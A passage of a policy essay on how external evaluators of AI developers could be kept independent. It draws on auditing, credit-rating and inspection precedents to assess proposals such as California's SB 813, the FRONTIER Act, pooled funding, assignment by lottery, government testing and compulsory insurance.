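The case for the American ban is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) used fees from before the ban to test whether companies that bought these services had to correct their published accounts more often. They found no significant link for internal auditing or systems design, two of the services that Congress banned. Companies that bought more tax advice, which the Act still allowed, corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business from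 the tax work.

This agrees with the study of consulting fees and going-concern warnings, though the measures in both studies may have been too crude to detect subtle leniency. Side business did matter for credit ratings in India. A ban on it is still a sensible precaution for AI evaluators, whose work is harder to check than company accounts. But a ban would not stop opinion shopping, which continued in America after the Act.

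The Act also imposed a cooling-off period. An audit firm may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. In *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, Lennox (2005) found that companies whose executives had once worked for their auditor were more likely to get a clean opinion. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management*, Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found little sign that companies that hired from their auditor manipulated their profits more. The studies show that these ties may matter, but both used data from before the Act, so they don't show whether one year is long enough to remove the effect.

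A one-year cooling-off period would probably do less in AI, because the Act covers a few senior posts at the client, whereas an evaluator's researchers could move to any of a developer's teams. A cooling-off period also doesn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job with the developer, unless it is long enough for the developer to lose interest in hiring them. The two-way period that Brundage and colleagues propose would at least cover people who move from a developer to an evaluator, like the two researchers in Bak-Coleman's examples.

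### Compulsory rotation

A rule that forces a company to change its auditor after a fixed number of years addresses repeat business most directly. An auditor that knows it cannot be reappointed has no future audit fees from the client to protect, so D falls to zero in the inequality for repeat business. The auditor then gains nothing from a slanted report unless it hopes to sell the client something else.

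Italy has required listed companies to rotate auditors since 1975. Auditors served three-year terms, which the company could renew twice. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that the accounts auditors accepted were less optimistic in the third term, when no renewal was possible, than in the first two. The hope of renewal may have made auditors more lenient in the earlier terms. But auditors also know a client better after six years, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

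Rotation also has drawbacks. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that newly appointed auditors in Italy worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal, but that clients' accounts were less reliable in the first three years than later. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality and Audit Fees* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) found that after South Korea made rotation compulsory in 2006, fees rose without any significant change in quality. Gujarat's old system barred auditors from working for the same plant more than three years running, but they still invented readings, probably because a plant could always hire another lenient auditor.

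Replacing the person in charge looks more promising than replacing the firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied China, where the partner who signs an audit must hand over after five years. Auditors made more corrections to clients' draft accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner knew that a colleague would soon see the same accounts, and the colleague had no past decisions to defend. Partner rotation is therefore well suited to the gradual loss of independence that psychologists call moral seduction.

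There are too few AI evaluators to copy the Italian rule. If METR had to leave Anthropic after three years, Anthropic would need a replacement, and the only other evaluators it has named are SecureBio, which specialises in biology, and Accenture, its business partner. Rotating people within an evaluator is easier, though METR has only about 35 people, six of them inside Anthropic. METR could begin by having each report's conclusions reviewed by someone who has not evaluated that developer before. This would take a few days per report and need no permission, except perhaps for access to confidential evidence.

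### What stays with the developer

The rules limit the developer's four decisions unequally.

| Decision | What the rules can change | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | They can exclude evaluators with certain owners, business or staff ties | Whom to invite from the rest, and whether to invite them again |
| Paying | They can ban or disclose fees and keep pay from depending on findings | Whether to offer free model use, and how much |
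| Access | They can set a minimum and require evaluators to disclose limits | Whether to agree to the minimum |
| Publication | They can limit redactions to fixed categories and let evaluators object in public | How to apply those categories to particular evidence |

The rules have changed payment and publication most. METR has done well-known work without charging fees, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given some assessors the right to publish unfavourable findings. Evaluators can insist on many of these terms themselves, because a developer that wants METR's name on a report has to accept METR's rules about money. For access, evaluators depend more on the developer's goodwill.

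The rules barely affect the developer's choice of evaluator, and excluding the worst candidates may even make that choice easier to defend. If ten organisations could evaluate a model and the rules exclude four with close ties to the developer, the developer can still pick the most lenient of the remaining six and point out that its evaluator meets the standard. An oversight body with the power to withdraw accreditation could act against an evaluator that was clearly too lenient, but it would first need to know which evaluators were lenient, and nobody has yet rechecked enough AI evaluations to tell.

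## What would change if developers did not choose or pay their evaluators?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The White House announced the promise after a meeting on 3 December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. As Sputnik reported it, each company can still choose and pay its own auditor. Reformers have proposed five arrangements that would let someone else make at least some of the developer's four decisions.

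| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who grants access | Bias it should reduce | Bias it could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from an approved list | The developer | The developer, or the law where it requires verification | Leniency bad enough to cost a licence | Competition to be the least demanding verifier on the list |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The developer, unless a law compels it | Hope of repeat business from one developer | Reluctance to offend the industry as a whole |
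| Assignment | A regulator or a lottery | The developer or a fund | The developer, unless a law compels it | Shopping and the choice of lenient evaluators | A wish to please whoever assigns the work |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | The government, if a law compels it | Dependence on developers' fees and goodwill | National and political interests, and fear of blame |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The developer, as a condition of cover | Leniency about harms the insurer would pay for | Neglect of harms it would not pay for |

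Developers still fund the work in every arrangement except government testing. The proposals differ mainly in whether an evaluator's income depends on pleasing a particular developer.

### Licensed verifiers that developers still hire

Lawmakers have gone furthest with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers against a standard. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators and the government requires those regulators to meet its safety goals. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued for a similar system, and Fathom, a non-profit, turned his version into a model law. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the reasoning is that officials know less about AI than the companies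 do and cannot update rules fast enough, while competing private verifiers can keep their methods up to date.

An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from lawsuits over harm if they met the standards of a private body that the state's attorney general had accredited. The legislature dropped the shield, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker version on 9 September 2026, although the AI Frontiers essay describes the bill as having failed. The signed law requires a state agency to decide how auditors can qualify as IVOs, but it does not require developers to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates" as long as its pay does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case.

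A companion law, AB 1405, covers all auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register, and they may not review their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that they may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. This rule covers people who move from a developer to an evaluator, a case missing from the checklist in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Newsom then ordered officials to finish much of the work in 2027 and to advise him on placing IVOs inside the leading companies.

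According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's support doesn't show that the laws are weak. However, the laws require little of OpenAI, and a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to request an assessment.

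In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a law that sets up a multi-year pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. An IVO's certificate would help a company in court but would not protect it completely. Cole and Cooley's warning about attaching legal advantages to good credit ratings also applies to these certificates.

The federal FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets different duties for two sizes of company:

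- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The IVO's work covers models that the company uses only in-house.

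The bill would take away most of the largest developers' control over what an IVO can see and whether its findings are disclosed. They would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits on that access in its report. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not suppress an unfavorable one. The developer would publish a redacted version, and an official could review redactions that seemed too broad.

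The developer would still choose and pay the IVO. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license IVOs and write their rules on conflicts of interest, so nobody yet knows how strict those rules would be. The bill's ban on fees that depend on results covers the annual auditors but does not expressly extend to IVOs.

The bill is still far from becoming law. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. Democrats won both chambers in November, which gives her more leverage, but if this Congress ends in early January without passing the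 bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would competition and licences keep verifiers honest?

Fathom (2026) argues that verifiers competing for customers would still be rigorous, provided the government withdraws the licence of any verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real outcomes. Competition could improve methods, but it made testers more lenient in New York's car emissions tests, where customers wanted to pass. Fathom's case therefore depends mostly on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

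In the simple theory of repeat business, the threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the loss is likely enough. Suppose an IVO's future work for one developer is worth $20 million, a lenient report raises its chance of keeping that work by 20 percentage points, and its licence is worth $60 million. The expected gain from leniency is $4 million, so leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above about 7 per cent. If the regulator acts only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster that exposes the report is 2 per cent, the expected loss is $1.2 million. Now suppose that a second team also repeats one assessment in ten and catches a lenient report four times in five. The chance of exposure rises to nearly 10 per cent and the expected loss to about $5.9 million, which is more than the expected gain.

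The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order such backchecks, as extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It does not require a particular number, and it does not say who would pay or whether a different IVO must do the work. After the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator kept assigning auditors but dropped the backchecks, so the under secretary might not use an optional power to order them.

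The bill would also make licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim proves by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be needed to attract small non-profits that could not survive one large lawsuit, but it leaves losing the licence as an IVO's main risk. An IVO would keep its licence after a failure if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rewards candour, but it could also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness as a precaution, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

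A threat to withdraw a verifier's licence is credible only if the market can do without that verifier. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large accounting firms remained. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, prosecutors settled instead of putting it on trial, and many observers thought they feared leaving only three large firms. If Commerce had licensed only three IVOs, it might also hesitate to withdraw a licence from one of them.

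Europe has run a similar system for medical devices since the 1990s. Governments approve private "notified bodies", and each manufacturer picks and pays one of them. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French regulators did not uncover the fraud until 2010. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too.

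The EU's later rules require unannounced visits at least once every five years. They also forbid a manufacturer to apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and require it to declare any earlier refusal. These last two rules directly limit shopping for a lenient body, and neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act's provisions on IVOs contain anything similar.

*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by a Fathom writer in the Washington Examiner, compares the work of an independent verification organization (IVO) to an independent crash test. That comparison counts against letting AI developers hire their testers, because carmakers don't choose who produces America's best-known crash-test ratings. The ratings come from the federal government and an institute funded by car insurers.

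### A common fund

The way the TÜV bodies were first set up gave inspectors more independence. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies do something similar before a disaster forces them to. Developers would pay into a fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors.

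Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large listed companies pay for their audits. That is much less than the $200 million or more a year that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest in embedded evaluation. But the contributions would already be enough to support several organisations the size of METR, and they would grow with the companies' spending.

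An evaluator whose client was the fund would not depend on any single developer's goodwill. The fund would rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but a voluntary fund could not compel developers to provide it. If a developer gave the fund's assessors only four days of access, their report would be as shallow as one from assessors the developer had paid directly.

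The fund could also face the same pressure to please developers that evaluators face now. Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year and one leaves after a harsh report. The fund loses a fifth of its income, and its director has a reason to make the next report gentler. Developers might steer the fund away from subjects they all want to avoid, such as their internal use of unreleased models. Rivalry would help a little, since each developer has an interest in strict tests of the others.

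A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their funding. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to help pay for the board that oversees their auditors, whether or not they like its work. A similar levy for AI would need a law, which could also require developers to give evaluators access.

### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

The United States came close to assigning credit raters after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. A new board with an investor majority would have picked the agency that gave the first rating to each bond built from pooled loans such as mortgages. The issuer would still have paid, and it could have bought further ratings from agencies of its choice. The plan would have changed who chose the rater more than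 who paid, whereas the 1974 change at Standard & Poor's mainly affected who paid.

House and Senate negotiators replaced the plan with a study. The final Dodd-Frank Act gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) two years to complete it, and told the SEC to then adopt the Senate's plan unless it found a better one. The SEC's staff reported in December 2012 and the commission held a public discussion in 2013, but it never created the board. Critics had argued that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to do it well, and that the board might assign an agency without the right expertise. They also feared that investors would take an assigned rating for a government endorsement, just when the same Act was removing ratings from federal rules. The delay probably mattered as much as these arguments, because by 2013 the crisis was fading from public attention, while the agencies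 and issuers still had the same interest in stopping the plan.

The SEC had already tried a milder rule, which required an issuer that hired one agency to rate such a bond to offer the same information to other agencies so that they could publish unsolicited ratings. They seldom did, because nobody would pay them. Similarly, if AI developers opened their models to every qualified evaluator, they might still get few second opinions unless someone paid for the work.

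Assigning auditors has also worked outside Gujarat. Since 2020, South Korean listed companies that have chosen their own auditor for six years must use, and pay, one that the financial regulator designates for the next three. An older Korean rule let the regulator designate auditors for companies it considered likely to manipulate their accounts. The accounting researchers Kim and Yi found in 2009 that profits at companies with designated auditors depended less on managers' estimates than at companies that chose freely. Those companies knew the regulator was watching them, which may explain part of the difference. Companies have complained about the fees that designated auditors charge, since they cannot switch to another auditor.

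Italian town councils appointed the auditors of their own accounts until a 2011 law replaced the appointments with a random draw from a register. The economist Silvia Vannutelli found that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The towns still pay the auditors, so this is a rare case of changing who chooses an auditor without changing who pays.

In the earlier example of five evaluators with persistently different methods, a developer that chose the lowest scorer would get a result about 4.7 points too low. A lottery would give the right result on average, although it would not make lenient evaluators stricter, and any single draw could still land on the lenient evaluator. More importantly, leniency would no longer bring in work, so evaluators would lose their reason to become more lenient.

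Developers would object to admitting an evaluator they had good reason to distrust, and giving them a limited right of refusal would add little bias. If a developer could strike one name from the five and always struck the strictest, the expected score would be about 1.2 points too low, a quarter of the bias under free choice. But the remaining evaluators would know that the strictest loses work, so a regulator would need to watch whose name developers kept striking.

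### Government testing

A government could do the testing itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an Energy Department programme to test the most powerful models before they went on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part, whereas CAISI's tests are voluntary. Representative Josh Gottheimer also wants compulsory government review and has said that outside audits alone are not enough, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter of the commentator Amuse on X.

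*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares government institutes, contractors, independent groups and AI companies as designers of tests. Government institutes come out best on secrecy and independence from the companies, and they can use classified information, which matters for tests involving weapons. But they are expensive, and developing every test in-house would not help independent evaluators to grow. For less sensitive subjects, Thurnherr and colleagues see a case for private groups, which can adapt faster and try more experimental methods. They also favour a bigger role for public bodies where both companies and outside evaluators have a reason to play down a risk.

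Government testers have interests of their own, including the success of their country's companies. An official may also lose her job if she approves a model that later causes a disaster, while few people will notice if she delays a safe model for six months. That could make government tests too strict about dangers that make headlines. An administration that sees AI as a race with China might instead push testers to be more lenient.

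The Office of Thrift Supervision, a US agency, went easy on the lenders it supervised. Their fees funded it, and they could switch to another regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to its supervision in 2007 and was in serious trouble within months. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010. A public body can therefore face the same temptation as a private auditor if the firms it oversees choose it and pay for it.

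Bank examination also suggests a way to check evaluators. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, on a fixed schedule that the banks do not control. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state examiners, who seemed to give more weight to the local economy. Because both inspected the same banks, the researchers could distinguish lenient examiners from sound banks. CAISI and a private verifier could likewise take turns evaluating the same developer, and a persistent gap between their findings would suggest a problem with one of them.

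### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead of hiring their own certifiers. The insurer would need an accurate view of the risk to price the policy, and it would bear the cost if its assessment was too lenient.

Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of insurance, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 2 per cent a year. Claims would then cost an average of $20 million a year. If a lenient evaluator persuades the insurer that the chance is 1 per cent, the insurer charges about $10 million plus its costs and profit, and loses about $10 million a year on average. The insurer would therefore pay well for an accurate evaluator and stop using one who was repeatedly wrong. The developer would still want a low estimate, but it would no longer employ the evaluator.

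LawAI argues that insurers would try to reduce the risk as well as measure it, because safer customers allow lower premiums, which attract more customers. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it also keeps whatever it saves on claims. Car insurers offer safety training and devices that monitor driving for these reasons.

Insurance gives the weakest reason to be careful about the catastrophes that most worry AI evaluators. This insurer pays only up to the limit of its cover, so an accident that did $100 billion of damage would cost it no more than one that did $1 billion, and it has little reason to pay for tests that could tell the two apart. It also pays only for harm that a court traces to the model. If a criminal used an AI system to plan an attack and left no evidence of having done so, the insurer would lose nothing by having overlooked that danger.

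Insurers may not want the business. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Those requests concern everyday errors, and insurers have even less experience pricing a disaster that has never happened. With hacking, insurers learned to charge for the risk without doing much to reduce it. Hacking insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' claims about their security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

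That history is a reasonable objection to relying on insurance soon, but a weaker objection to the principle. A law could require the insurer to commission a test and guarantee it access, which cyber insurers mostly lacked. But if no insurer would sell the cover at any price, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, and lawmakers would come under heavy pressure to lower the requirement.

Trout (2024) proposes a government programme instead of private insurance. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join and pay fees that reflected the risk they created, so the government could reward safer conduct directly. Officials would have to estimate that risk, and the scheme would have the same strengths and weaknesses as government testing. Trout concedes that a government would be in no better position than an insurer after an existential disaster, because nobody would be left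 to pay.

### Few evaluators, many secrets

All five arrangements need more qualified evaluators than exist. A lottery does little if only two organisations can enter it, and a biology specialist such as SecureBio cannot replace a team that tests models' hacking skills. The newsletter that reported Gottheimer's plan illustrates the problem with an imaginary country where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. Europe had a milder version of this problem when it tightened its rules on medical devices. So few notified bodies qualified that the EU had to postpone its deadlines by years.

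The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after Commerce first licenses one that can take on the work. But a single IVO with spare capacity would be enough to start that year, and every very large developer might then have to hire it. That would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient verifier, but it would also make the verifier too important to lose its licence.

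A shortage of evaluators is a stronger argument against banning developers from choosing them than against assigning evaluators to developers, because the same few organisations could do the same tests whoever assigned them. Assignment would add delay if the organisation a developer would have called is busy elsewhere. It would also cause some mismatches between evaluators and tests, which separate lists for biology, hacking and internal monitoring would reduce.

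Secrecy is a harder problem, because evaluators whom a regulator rotates among developers will eventually learn the secrets of several competitors. Developers have good reason to fear leaks, and a lottery could assign OpenAI an evaluator in which Anthropic owns shares. The right to strike a name would help with that, as would rules excluding anyone with a stake in a rival. Accountants already audit competing companies under strict duties of confidence, but they don't usually see anything as valuable as a new training method. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that developers will redact more when evaluators get deeper access. A government official with the right to see the redacted passages, as the FRONTIER Act provides, could at least confirm that the redactions were proper.

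Cost is the weakest practical objection, although someone has to pay. Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face used $400,000 of AI processing, with credits supplied by OpenAI. An evaluator that had to buy the processing itself could not do many such inquiries. But processing for ten a year would cost Koivula and Tlaie's fund $4 million, less than half the smallest contribution they expect from a single leading company.

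Recent proposals for evaluating AI developers let them choose their evaluators. A June 2026 proposal from Anthropic for compulsory evaluation, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and let evaluators publish criticism of it, but each developer would still "engage" its own. The FRONTIER Act would similarly have developers "retain" an IVO. The under secretary could instead assign each developer an IVO from the licensed list and have the developer pay, as South Korea's regulator does for company audits. The act's rules on licences, access and reports could stay as they are.
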